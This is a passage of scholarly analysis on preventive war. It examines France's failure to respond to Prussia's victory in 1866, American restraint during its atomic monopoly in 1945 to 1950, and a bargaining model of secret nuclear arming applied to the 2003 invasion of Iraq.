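Even if mobilisation took only a month, as Randon estimated, an order given after Königgrätz would have come too late to have an army ready before Austria signed the preliminary peace. To meet that date, Napoleon would have had to mobilise by 26 June on Randon's estimate, or by 26 May on his own. Both dates fall before Königgrätz, when he still expected a long war. An order on 4 July would have produced an army in early August on Randon's estimate, after the preliminary peace but before the final treaty, and in early September on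 Napoleon's, after the final treaty.

This is fairly good evidence for the claim about response time. French leaders recognised the shift, and several of them wanted to fight, but Austria was defeated before the French army could be ready. The evidence would be stronger if Napoleon had ordered an attack and it had come too late. He never gave the order, and his remarks to Cowley suggest he also doubted that France would gain from a confrontation.

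### The bill for neutrality

France was also too late to bargain. While Austria could still win, French neutrality was valuable to Prussia, and Bismarck had at times let Napoleon expect a reward for it. But by the time French ministers had decided what to ask for, the peace terms were ready for signature. Benedetti, the French ambassador, raised the subject at Nikolsburg, and Bismarck brushed him aside.

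About a month after the battle, France demanded territory on the left bank of the Rhine that it had lost after the defeat of Napoleon I. Bismarck refused, risking a war on two fronts while Prussian troops were still busy in Austria. Napoleon III did not pursue the demand. He had obtained a promise that the south German states would remain independent, and in September he issued a circular that presented the summer's events as a French success. Prussia, the rising state, had made a small concession and France, the declining state, had accepted it, much as the theory predicts after a completed shift.

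But the French government could not treat the matter as closed. *From Nikolsburg to Ems* describes a dynasty that depended on appearances and kept looking for a success to offset Königgrätz, which it needed more after each failure. In 1867 Napoleon tried to buy Luxembourg from the Dutch king. Prussian troops still held the fortress there, as they had under the old Confederation.

Bismarck at first gave vague support to France's purchase of Luxembourg. Over the winter he stalled the French while negotiating military alliances with the south German states. When Napoleon pressed him in March 1867, Bismarck encouraged German politicians to denounce the sale. By 30 April the French army had recalled its officers and non-commissioned officers from leave, and Bavaria had promised Prussia 60,000 men for a war. The powers then agreed to make Luxembourg neutral, so France again got nothing. Bismarck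 had used delay to gain allies, as China did against Japan in 1915.

Napoleon had good military reasons to back down. At the end of August 1866 he had ordered a new breech-loading rifle, the Chassepot, to match Prussia's needle gun. Officials expected re-equipping the army to take at least eighteen months, and contemporaries saw this delay as his main reason for avoiding war in the meantime. France might have been able to move soldiers to the Rhine within two months, but it could not have re-equipped them to fight the Prussians in that time.

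Enlarging the army took longer still. A commission of generals began work in November 1866 and soon called for a force of 800,000, with a mobile national guard to hold the fortresses and coasts. Marshal Niel, who wrote the plan, replaced Randon as war minister. The public was furious, and the government weakened the plan before submitting it to the legislature in March 1867. In petitions, workers said that they could not spare their sons and that nobody was threatening the frontier. When deputies resumed the debate in December, they proposed more than a hundred amendments and passed most of them. Niel still added 200 companies, 25 artillery batteries and 20,000 horses before the law was ready.

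Prussia also grew stronger during these years. In 1867 the North German Confederation had 312,000 men on active service and could call on 500,000 trained reservists, according to Weapons and Warfare. By 1870 Germany, including the southern states, could mobilise more than a million men.

Leaders on both sides disagreed about whom time favoured. In May 1867 Moltke wrote to his brother that war was bound to come, and that it would suit Prussia best to have it at once, while Austria was probably busy in the East. Bismarck wanted to delay until Prussia was stronger and the south Germans were more willing to join it. A year later an anonymous French pamphlet called for a short preventive war before Prussia could equal France. But in 1869 Napoleon told his generals that Prussia would soon run out of money and soldiers, and that France should wait. If both governments think they are rising, neither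 has a preventive motive, and this may explain the peace of the late 1860s better than the speed of Prussia's victory does.

### Why war came in 1870

The last crisis began in July 1870, when a relative of the Prussian king became a candidate for the Spanish throne. France declared war on 19 July. By early September the Germans had captured Napoleon III and his empire had fallen.

Some historians trace the war to what Prussia left undone in 1866. Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden, with 8 million inhabitants and 200,000 trained soldiers, remained outside the Confederation. Napoleon warned the British foreign minister in 1868 that if Bismarck absorbed them, "our guns will go off of themselves." The same year, Benedetti reported that Bismarck meant to unite north and south, and would use force if France openly stood in his way. On this reading, Königgrätz had brought only part of the shift in power,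 and France could still try to prevent the rest.

Fear of the next shift in power does not easily explain why France went to war in 1870, because it gave France less reason to attack then than in 1867. German unification was going badly in early 1870. Bavarian voters had just replaced a pro-Prussian government with a party that wanted independence, and Württemberg's prime minister said his state wanted to stay as it was.

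The stalemate gave Bismarck a reason to want a war. Wawro argues that he needed a French invasion to bring the southern states to Prussia's side. He provoked France by financing a railway through Switzerland and then hinting at its strategic value, and by encouraging talk of making the Prussian king German emperor. In the standard theory, a rising state prefers to wait because its position will improve anyway, but Prussia's position had stopped improving, and a war with France could make it improve again.

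Two French observers in Berlin saw less danger. Stoffel, the military attaché, wrote in August 1869 that Prussia would do all it could to avoid a war, though he thought one was inevitable. Benedetti repeatedly said that Prussia would not attack unless provoked. Both could have been right even if Bismarck wanted a war, as long as he wanted France to start it. But Bismarck could not make France declare war, and the French government had its own reasons to do so.

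The opposition gained ground in the 1869 elections, winning 74 of 292 seats. In May 1870, Napoleon won a plebiscite on a more liberal constitution by 7.3 million votes to 1.5 million, but a fifth of the soldiers voted against him. The Prussian attaché reported that the soldiers' votes had convinced Napoleon that the best way to keep his army out of politics was to use it. Wawro concludes that Napoleon had come to see a victory over Prussia as a way to restore his authority.

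Much of the evidence for this comes from foreign diplomats and agents, who were guessing at Napoleon's motives. Wawro also thinks that almost everyone in France wanted a war with Prussia, which is hard to reconcile with the petitions against conscription. Still, what most people wanted mattered less than what Napoleon thought would save his throne. The Prussian attaché noted in March 1870 that every speech in parliament mentioned Sadowa, the French name for Königgrätz.

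The speed of Prussia's victory was not enough to cause the war of 1870, but it contributed to it. It prevented both a French attack in 1866 and a bargain that might have made the result easier for France to accept. Wawro thinks war could as easily have come in 1867, 1868 or 1869. The war came soon after Niel told the emperor's council, in February 1869, that France was armed as never before. Since the peace ended at about the time France thought it had recovered, the quick victory seems to have postponed war rather than lastingly reduced the risk of it.

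Delay helped France in some ways and hurt it in others. In 1866 the Prussian army was about three times the size of the French force that Wawro considers ready for war. At the start of August 1870, 384,000 Germans faced 262,000 French, a ratio of about one and a half to one, and the French now had the better rifle. But in July 1866 most of Prussia's army was in Bohemia, still facing an Austrian army, while in 1870 France fought alone.

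### Whether France lacked time or a plan

France could not have mobilised a large army in time in July 1866, but a smaller attack might have been feasible if the army had prepared one. Lee (2006) argues in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* that a declining state's plan is the main influence on whether it attacks.

Lee distinguishes two kinds of plan. In a war of attrition, an army attacks the enemy's main force head-on until losses break it, which usually takes a lot of time and resources. In a war of manoeuvre, an army goes around the enemy's line or through a weak point, cuts enemy commanders off from their troops, and traps the enemy force. Germany's invasion of France in 1940 is the best-known success of manoeuvre.

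Lee argues that a manoeuvre plan makes preventive war more likely in three ways. The state with the plan expects to win quickly and with few losses. It also expects to lose this chance as its rival grows stronger, because the rival will then have enough troops to close the gaps in its defences. And since the plan depends on surprise, the rival underestimates the danger and offers too little to prevent a war.

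Lee tested this on twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which the relative size of the two economies changed by at least a fifth in about a decade. The declining state started a war in all five cases where it had a manoeuvre plan. But only two of the seven cases with an attrition plan passed peacefully, so half of the theory failed. This failure matters less for the point about preventive war, because the rising state attacked first in four of the five attrition cases that ended in war. The exception was Austria-Hungary, a declining state that started a war in 1914.

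The pattern is striking, but it rests on only twelve cases, eight of which ended in one of the two world wars. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that wants a war will look for a plan to fight a quick one. Lee replies that Austria-Hungary went to war without such a plan, which shows that wanting a plan is not enough to get one, but this is only one example.

Lee classifies France in 1870 as a declining state with a manoeuvre plan. When the declining state starts a war, he records only the plan in force at that moment, so the result is not direct evidence about July 1866. He also rates France as markedly superior to Germany militarily in this period, based on its soldiers and military spending. That measure reflects little of an army's ability to get its men into position, as the numbers at the frontier in August 1870 show.

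In July 1866 Prussia's western territory, including Cologne, Düsseldorf and the industrial towns of the Ruhr, was an obvious target for a quick French strike. It lay far from the main Prussian army in Bohemia. In *Memorandum on the Possible War between Prussia and Austria*, Moltke had argued for using every available force against Austria, including the 8th Army Corps from the Rhineland. Even 100,000 French soldiers might have done serious harm in the west before Prussia could bring enough troops back.

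Napoleon lacked everything else such a strike needed. His infantry units were half empty, he had no supplies for a campaign, and his soldiers still carried muzzle-loading rifles. He could not rely on surprise either, because the Prussian attaché had reported accurately on his weakness. This fits another part of Lee's argument, that when a state has no manoeuvre plan, a rival can judge its strength and offer it suitable concessions. Bismarck judged France's strength correctly and conceded very little.

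France therefore lacked time mainly because it lacked preparations. If Napoleon had brought his units up to strength in April and stored supplies near the Rhine, he could have threatened Prussia's western provinces within days of Königgrätz. But he would have had to spend money and alarm his neighbours to prepare for a Prussian victory he did not expect. A war that lasted into 1867 would have given him months to correct his mistake, but the preliminary peace came about three weeks after the battle.

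## The American atomic monopoly and the first Soviet test, 1945–1950

Between 1945 and 1949, power shifted suddenly between the United States and the Soviet Union twice, in opposite directions. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with bombs it had built in secret. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, years before American intelligence thought this likely. Each shift left one of the two states facing a much more dangerous rival, but that state did not attack. France did not have time to raise an army in 1866, but lack of time explains much less about these two cases.

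### What Stalin knew and what he did

Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb when it surprised most of the world in 1945. Soviet agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. The best known, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at the Los Alamos laboratory and passed on details of the plutonium bomb. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Harry Truman also told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual power.

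Stalin's agents had told him that the Americans were building a bomb, but he made little use of this warning. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the Soviet atomic project as small before August 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria and turned the project into a crash programme. He apparently needed to see the bomb destroy a city before he would commit resources on that scale.

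The Soviet Union lacked the means to launch a preventive attack, however early it learned of the bomb. The American laboratories and factories were far beyond the reach of Soviet bombers, and until the summer of 1945 the two countries were allies in a war that had devastated the Soviet Union. The first shift therefore provides little evidence about how response time affects the likelihood of war.

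The Soviet Union could still have given way, as the theory expects of a state that has lost strength. American officials hoped for something like this when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London in September 1945, but the Soviet delegation took a hard line. Stalin believed that the United States had used the bomb partly to deprive him of gains in the Far East and to dictate the postwar settlement. He called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness", and Holloway attributes it to his fear that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. This is also a commitment problem, because the United States could not bind itself to stop at its first demands.

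Stalin also worked to reverse the shift. While his scientists built a bomb, he strengthened Soviet air defences and reorganised his ground and air forces for large offensives. If the United States attacked, the Soviet army could push the Western powers out of continental Europe and the Middle East. In 1946 the two governments negotiated at the United Nations over international control of atomic energy, but the talks failed.

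### How many bombs the United States had

For much of this period the American stockpile was tiny. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* lists its size at the end of each year. Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) describes most of the war plans that American officers drew up at the time.

| End of year | American bombs | War planning |
|---|---|---|
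| 1945 | 6 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorse atomic attacks on industrial areas and cities |
| 1946 | 11 | Pincher: an immediate air offensive, and mobilisation for an invasion |
| 1947 | 32 | Broiler: a similar offensive with fewer forces |
| 1948 | 110 | Crankshaft: attacks on factories, refineries, transport and command posts |
| 1949 | 235 | Offtackle: a long war, with the Allies fighting their way back into Europe |
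| 1950 | 369 | Offtackle still in force |

Even these numbers are higher than what the United States could have used at short notice. In early 1947 it probably had the parts for about seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. By June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. Few Americans knew any of this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, said in a 1949 speech that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

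The United States was limited by what its bombs could achieve as well as by how many it had. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs asked a committee what an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would achieve. In the Harmon Report of May 1949, the committee said it expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the population's will to fight, and that it might even unite people behind the government. The committee thought the main benefit of such an attack was that nothing else could do serious damage so quickly.

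The Joint Chiefs built this conclusion into the war plan Offtackle, which they approved in December 1949. They expected Soviet armies to advance in Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and did not expect bombing to stop them. The Western allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union from there, and eventually land in Europe again. Campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 would decide the war. Holloway concludes from fragmentary evidence that Soviet planners imagined much the same war.

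Such a war would have destroyed much of what the two sides were competing for. In Powell's model, if war destroys at least half of the prize, no shift in the odds of victory is large enough to make a patient declining state attack. The main prize for the United States was a free and prosperous Western Europe, and American planners expected to lose most of it at the start of a war. On this reckoning, the United States could use its monopoly to hurt the Soviet Union badly, but it was far from having a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals.

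### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The blockade was the most serious confrontation of the monopoly years and is the best case for studying how the bomb affected American policy.

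The American atomic monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting the Berlin blockade. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that Germany was central to the Cold War because the Soviet Union could not let the Western powers make West Germany as strong and independent as they liked. In 1948 those powers were preparing to set up a West German state. Seen this way, the blockade was an attempt to resist a coming shift in power without going to war.

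The monopoly may have limited how far Stalin went in the Berlin blockade. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, the same type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima. The Air Force had not modified these aircraft to carry atomic bombs, but Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in those years. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft supplying Berlin. Doing so would have forced the Western powers to choose between retreat and war. But Stalin had other reasons for restraint. The blockade let him apply pressure without firing, and he had little reason to want a war with them so soon after the last one, whether or not they had the bomb.

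There is less evidence that the bombers forced Stalin to back down. He kept the Berlin blockade going for about ten months after they arrived, and the airlift got the city through a winter, which explains his retreat at least as well. American officials nevertheless came to believe that their mixture of restraint and resolve had worked. Truman repeated the gesture in July 1950, after the Korean War began, by sending atomic-capable B-29s to Britain and Guam without atomic bombs.

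The bombers do not seem to have provoked Stalin into escalating either. The blockade did more to alarm the West. In September 1948 Truman endorsed a policy paper directing the armed forces to plan for the prompt use of atomic weapons in war. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the blockade and the creation of Soviet satellite states with turning Truman towards atomic deterrence and leading to the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. If Holloway is right that the bomb made Soviet policy more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, such an advantage can prevent a war without settling the dispute.

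### A test that came four years early

In July 1948 the director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, with a remote possibility of a test in mid-1950. Several agencies reached the same conclusion in a joint estimate a year later. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on 29 August 1949, when it tested a bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The test came nearly four years before the date American intelligence had considered most probable, but twenty months after the target the Soviet government had set in 1946.

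Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, gives several reasons for the error. Soviet security was very tight. CIA analysts concentrated on Soviet intentions and treated atomic research as marginal. They overlooked reports from the CIA's own agents that eastern Germany was producing purified calcium, which the Soviet Union needed to make uranium metal. They also did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951, so spying accounts for only part of the mistake.

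The United States was lucky to detect the test. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, assigned the Army Air Forces to detect foreign atomic explosions, but an interim network did not operate routinely until the spring of 1949. On 3 September of that year, a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The network's 111 previous alarms had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

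Six days later, according to Foreign Policy, Hillenkoetter told Truman that there was "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. The Air Force sent more aircraft to collect samples, the British made their own flights north of Scotland, and the US Navy found traces in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. On 20 September, a CIA office that had little contact with the scientists repeated that a Soviet bomb was most likely in mid-1953. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

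The United States had taken 25 days to recognise the test. The announcement probably stunned Stalin, who did not know that the Americans could detect a test from so far away. He had wanted to keep the bomb secret so that they would not speed up their own programme. In its reply, the Soviet government did not admit to a test and tried to give the impression that it had had the bomb since 1947. A rival that believed this would have thought it was too late to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

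In October, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that his agency had been wrong by only a few months and that the test had not taken it by surprise. McMahon, who chaired the committee, read out the estimate, which had put the first test in mid-1953. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Another member, Chet Holifield, defended the CIA, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries.

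### Whether surprise closed the opportunity

If the shift in power was the Soviet Union getting its first bomb, it was over before anyone in Washington knew about it. But the Soviet Union took longer to build an arsenal. It did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. Burr writes that it had only a handful of usable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

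American officials overestimated this progress but still thought they had time. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already reach the north-western United States and return. Six months later the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, named 1954 as the year when Soviet atomic strength might become disastrous for the United States. The United States had atomic bombs, aircraft to carry them, and about four years before the date it feared. The surprise of the Soviet test therefore left the opportunity for a preventive war open, but it shortened the time American leaders thought they had and made the question of whether to start one more urgent.

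The United States could realistically choose only between general war and no attack, because it would probably have struggled to find every important site for a quick raid. American intelligence knew so little about the Soviet programme that it misjudged the date of the first test by years.

North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's support in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test ended the American monopoly. Burr argues that the bomb emboldened Stalin to approve the invasion. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, which freed Chinese leaders to help in Korea. The timing fits Holloway's account better. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, not to attack. Stalin changed his mind only in January 1950, when the Soviet Union had produced barely enough plutonium for three bombs,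 including the one it had tested.

### Who wanted a preventive war

In the best-known civilian proposal, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the first years after the war that the United States should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority controlling all atomic weapons, and threaten war if it refused. He thought Stalin would probably give in, but accepted that the threat would be worthless unless the United States was prepared to carry it out. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, names Russell and Winston Churchill among those whose reasoning supported using the monopoly before it ended.

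Russell's plan depended on Stalin giving in, but the evidence from 1945 suggests that he would have resisted, since he treated even implied atomic pressure as a reason to concede nothing. Giving up his programme would also have left him without a bomb if the United States broke its promises. If he had refused, the threat would have led to a war that American planners did not expect to win quickly.

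American officers who argued for striking first usually began from the lesson of Pearl Harbor. They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. General Orvil Anderson took this reasoning furthest. In a report on the bombing of Japan, he argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy America, so destroying that force is defence. He taught a similar doctrine as head of the Air War College from 1947. After he recommended a preventive war against the Soviet Union in a 1950 interview, the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post.

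In a secret memorandum in April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive war that relied heavily on atomic weapons. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, argued for preventive war publicly in a speech in Boston in August 1950, saying that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

The idea had also reached the president through official channels. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, the Joint Chiefs asked a board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess what the bomb meant for war. In December 1947 the board recommended that the United States revise its idea of aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. They left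 the decision to him and did not try to discredit the idea. The secretary of defense, James Forrestal, added a note on a proposed law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

Forrestal's note could be read as permission for a preemptive attack on an enemy that was about to strike, while Anderson's doctrine would justify a preventive war years before any Soviet attack was possible. Gentile argues that preemption and prevention overlapped in practice, because American planners thought mainly about how to win a war and much less about how to deter one.

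Truman rejected preventive war, and later wrote in his memoirs that the only thing war prevents is peace. Gentile warns that the memoirs describe the late 1940s in the language of deterrence that became common afterwards, so they are imperfect evidence of what Truman thought at the time. Better evidence is that he never made preventive war official policy, before or after the Soviet test. Bernard Brodie, a leading strategist of the period, later recalled that preventive war was a live issue among only "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans.

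Before the test, the United States was also under little pressure to decide whether to adopt a preventive strategy, since a government that expected a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 could put off the question for years. It had declined to adopt one by 1949, but it did not face the choice with a Soviet bomb already in existence until 1950.

### The refusal in NSC 68

Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, drafted most of NSC 68, which reached Truman in April 1950. It compares four courses of action: current policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of strength. NSC 68 takes the case for war seriously. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already fighting the West by other means, and that democracies might be unable to mobilise their strength except in wartime. NSC 68 calls the second argument powerful in the light of history.

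Their first objection was military. They expected an atomic attack to do great damage but not to make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. According to the text reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Joint Chiefs judged that in 1950 those forces were ready to overrun Western Europe, with the possible exception of Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. The long war that followed would destroy many of the people and institutions that the United States wanted to protect.

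The drafters also expected that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and doubt that the war was just, and that even more people in Western Europe would feel the same. They thought the United States would struggle to build a stable international order after such a war, even if it won. They made an exception for preemption, saying that the United States should try to strike first if a Soviet attack was on its way or about to come.

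They also wrote that the United States was unwilling to threaten atomic attack to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. They believed that atomic superiority discouraged Soviet aggression for the time being, but they did not think it could improve the American position by itself. Their assessment of this large advantage was modest, even though they wanted a much more ambitious policy.

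The drafters recommended the rapid build-up, which they expected to push the year of danger beyond 1954. But they thought the build-up itself carried a risk of war, and that this risk would rise the longer the United States delayed.

### A wasting asset

In an article on American strategy between 1949 and 1954, Trachtenberg described the American nuclear lead as a "wasting asset". The lead lost value each year as the Soviet arsenal grew, so American leaders had a reason to take advantage of it while it lasted. A government with this motive can start a war, but it can also pursue tougher diplomacy and accept a higher risk of war.

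Trachtenberg finds the second kind of thinking in NSC 68. He argues that its drafters wanted an advantage so overwhelming that the Soviet Union would retreat without a fight, and he points to the document's stated aim "to check and to roll back" the Soviet drive for domination. Many readers have instead treated NSC 68 as a plan to contain the Soviet Union. Nitze wrote of accepting a greater risk of general war to reach a satisfactory settlement. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, held similar views, and after leaving office he complained to Truman that President Eisenhower's policy was weak.

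The United States began serious rearmament only in late 1950, after war had broken out in Korea, and took two more years to transform the military balance. By then Truman was about to leave office. The Eisenhower administration still discussed rolling back Soviet power, and as part of that debate Eisenhower worried in 1953 about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. By the end of 1954, the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

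The United States responded slowly to the first Soviet test. It took 25 days to recognise and announce the test, more than a year to decide on large-scale rearmament, and about two years to carry it out. The total, a little over three years, is close to the time the Soviet Union needed to start producing bombs in quantity. If the United States had wanted to rearm before attacking, it would have had very little time to spare.

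Historians disagree about how close the United States came to wanting preventive war. A roundtable on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, summarises Trachtenberg's view that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars have thought. An article on the history site Bunk takes nearly the opposite position, that the dominant figures in American policy considered preventive war fundamentally un-American. Both can be partly right. Officials at the top of the government were clearly concerned that the American advantage was ending, but Anderson lost his command for openly supporting starting a war. Trachtenberg's evidence on NSC 68 better supports the view that American policy was to apply pressure at the risk of war than the view that officials planned to start one.

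### Explaining the restraint

A shortage of bombs is a good explanation for American restraint until about 1948, but a much weaker one afterwards. By the end of 1952 the United States had about a thousand bombs, according to the NRDC, and the Soviet Union had very few. If the shortage had been the main obstacle, preventive war should have become more attractive in Washington as the stockpile grew, but Eisenhower rejected it too.

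The Soviet army in Europe was an obstacle to an American atomic attack throughout these years. It could respond by taking the places the United States most wanted to protect, and American planners believed that bombing could not prevent this. NSC 68 put this argument first.

The Office of Net Assessment study considers moral aversion to starting a war the most important explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy gives a similar account in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), adding that American leaders did not want to look like the aggressor and thought the public would not tolerate such an attack. The objection was to striking first, since the same government had bombed two Japanese cities and planned to bomb dozens of Soviet ones if war came. Moral aversion probably mattered, but its effect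 is hard to separate from military caution, because a preventive war also looked unwise on military grounds. The evidence would show that morality was enough only if a president had refused to attack despite believing that a war would be quick and have few costs for the United States.

War-weariness is most plausible as an explanation for the first years after the war, when all the main Allies demobilised to varying degrees and few people expected another world war soon. It is a weaker explanation by 1950. Truman sent troops to Korea within days of the invasion, and NSC 68 said that the public would probably support even a war that the United States had started.

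The United States could also respond to Soviet gains by building up its own strength, an option many declining states lack. In 1949 it devoted about 22 per cent of its national output to its armed forces, foreign aid and investment combined, and only 6 per cent to the armed forces. NSC 68 estimated that in an emergency the country could raise the combined share to more than half. The defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953. A state with that much unused capacity has less reason to gamble on an early war.

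## Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes: Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025–2026

The United States let the Soviet Union build its bomb, but in 2003 it invaded Iraq over a nuclear programme that no longer existed. In 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iran, which had enriched a lot of uranium but had not built a weapon. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how a government can come to attack on such evidence, and is the strongest reply to the claim that a fait accompli brings peace. In its model, a rival settles once a shift in power is complete, but a rival that fears a surprise shift may attack on suspicion, before it knows whether one is under way.

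### Shifts that states choose to make

Most models of preventive war treat a power shift as something that happens to states, like economic growth. Debs and Monteiro argue that the shifts large and fast enough to cause a war almost always come from a decision to arm. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, illustrates the point with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Their economies were gaining on the American one, but neither country built a powerful military or a nuclear weapon, and the United States never saw them as a threat. Iran was, if anything, falling behind economically, but building a bomb would have made it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

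If a state chooses whether to cause a shift in power, a rival can try to deter it. The state has to pay for a weapon years before the weapon is ready, which gives the rival time to attack.

1. A state decides whether to invest in a weapon.
2. Its rival looks for signs of the investment and may miss them.
3. The rival attacks or waits.
4. If it waits, any weapon arrives, and the two sides bargain at the new odds.

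### Arming in secret

A simplified version, using the earlier odds, shows how this works. The state would win a war with probability 0.3 without the weapon and 0.7 with it, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Both sides care only about the long run. The rival makes the offers and concedes only what the state could get by fighting. If no weapon arrives, the rival keeps 0.76 of the prize and the state gets 0.24. If one does, the rival keeps 0.44 and the state gets 0.56. The rival can expect 0.56 if it attacks before the weapon arrives. The state spends 0.08 on the weapon.

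Suppose the rival can see everything. If the state invests, the rival will attack, because 0.56 is better than 0.44. The state would pay for the weapon and still end up with 0.24, so it does not invest, and the rival has no reason to attack. The threat of war prevents what would have been a large, rapid shift in power, and no war occurs.

Now suppose the rival has only an even chance of detecting the investment, although it never raises a false alarm. If it attacked only after detecting something, investing would bring the state an extra 0.32 half the time, or 0.16 on average, for a cost of 0.08. The state would therefore invest. The rival can work this out too, so finding nothing no longer reassures it. It prefers to attack if

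qD(1 − d) > d,

where q is the chance it gives to a hidden programme, D is the rise in the state's odds of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. This is Powell's condition with the shift multiplied by the chance that it is real. Here the rival attacks if q is above 0.2 ÷ 0.32, or 0.625.

Both sides have to be unpredictable. A state that always armed would always be attacked, so arming would be pointless. But if it never armed, the rival would attack only on evidence, and the state would then gain by arming. In equilibrium the state arms with probability 0.77, and the rival attacks half the time when it has found no evidence of arming. The probability of war is 0.69, and one war in six is against a state that is not arming. The state arms without being attacked, achieving a fait accompli, 19 per cent of the time.

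| Share of prize that war destroys | Chance of detection | Chance that the state arms | Chance of war | Wars against a state that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 87% |

Real governments do not choose at random, and the probabilities depend on invented numbers, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. With the more destructive war, a chance of detection above 0.75 is enough to keep the peace. The less destructive a preventive war is, the more often it hits a state that is not arming, which Debs and Monteiro consider one of their main results. When war destroys only a twentieth of the prize, the rival will attack even if it thinks the chance that the state is arming is just 13 per cent. The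 state then rarely arms, so most of the wars are mistakes.

This weakens the case for fast shifts without refuting it. War never follows the arrival of the weapon in this model, as the claim about completed change predicts. The risk of war comes earlier, and a faster programme can increase it because the rival has fewer chances to detect the programme. But the rival in the model can always attack before the weapon arrives. If it needed more time to attack than the programme takes, or suspected nothing, the state would complete the shift without a war. Similarly, in Dong's model of stalled negotiations, uncertainty protects a state only if others have little suspicion of it.

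### Iraq in 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear bomb programme in Iraq that Western intelligence had mostly missed. The inspectors left in 1998. In a joint estimate in October 2002, most American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had restarted the programme. They thought it could build a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it got the nuclear material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed.

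In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Saddam Hussein could get a bomb, but "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." The rival in the model reasons similarly. It does not wait for proof if the possible loss is large and it expects to lose little by fighting.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. It also concluded that he hoped to rebuild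 the programme once sanctions ended, and that he had stayed ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

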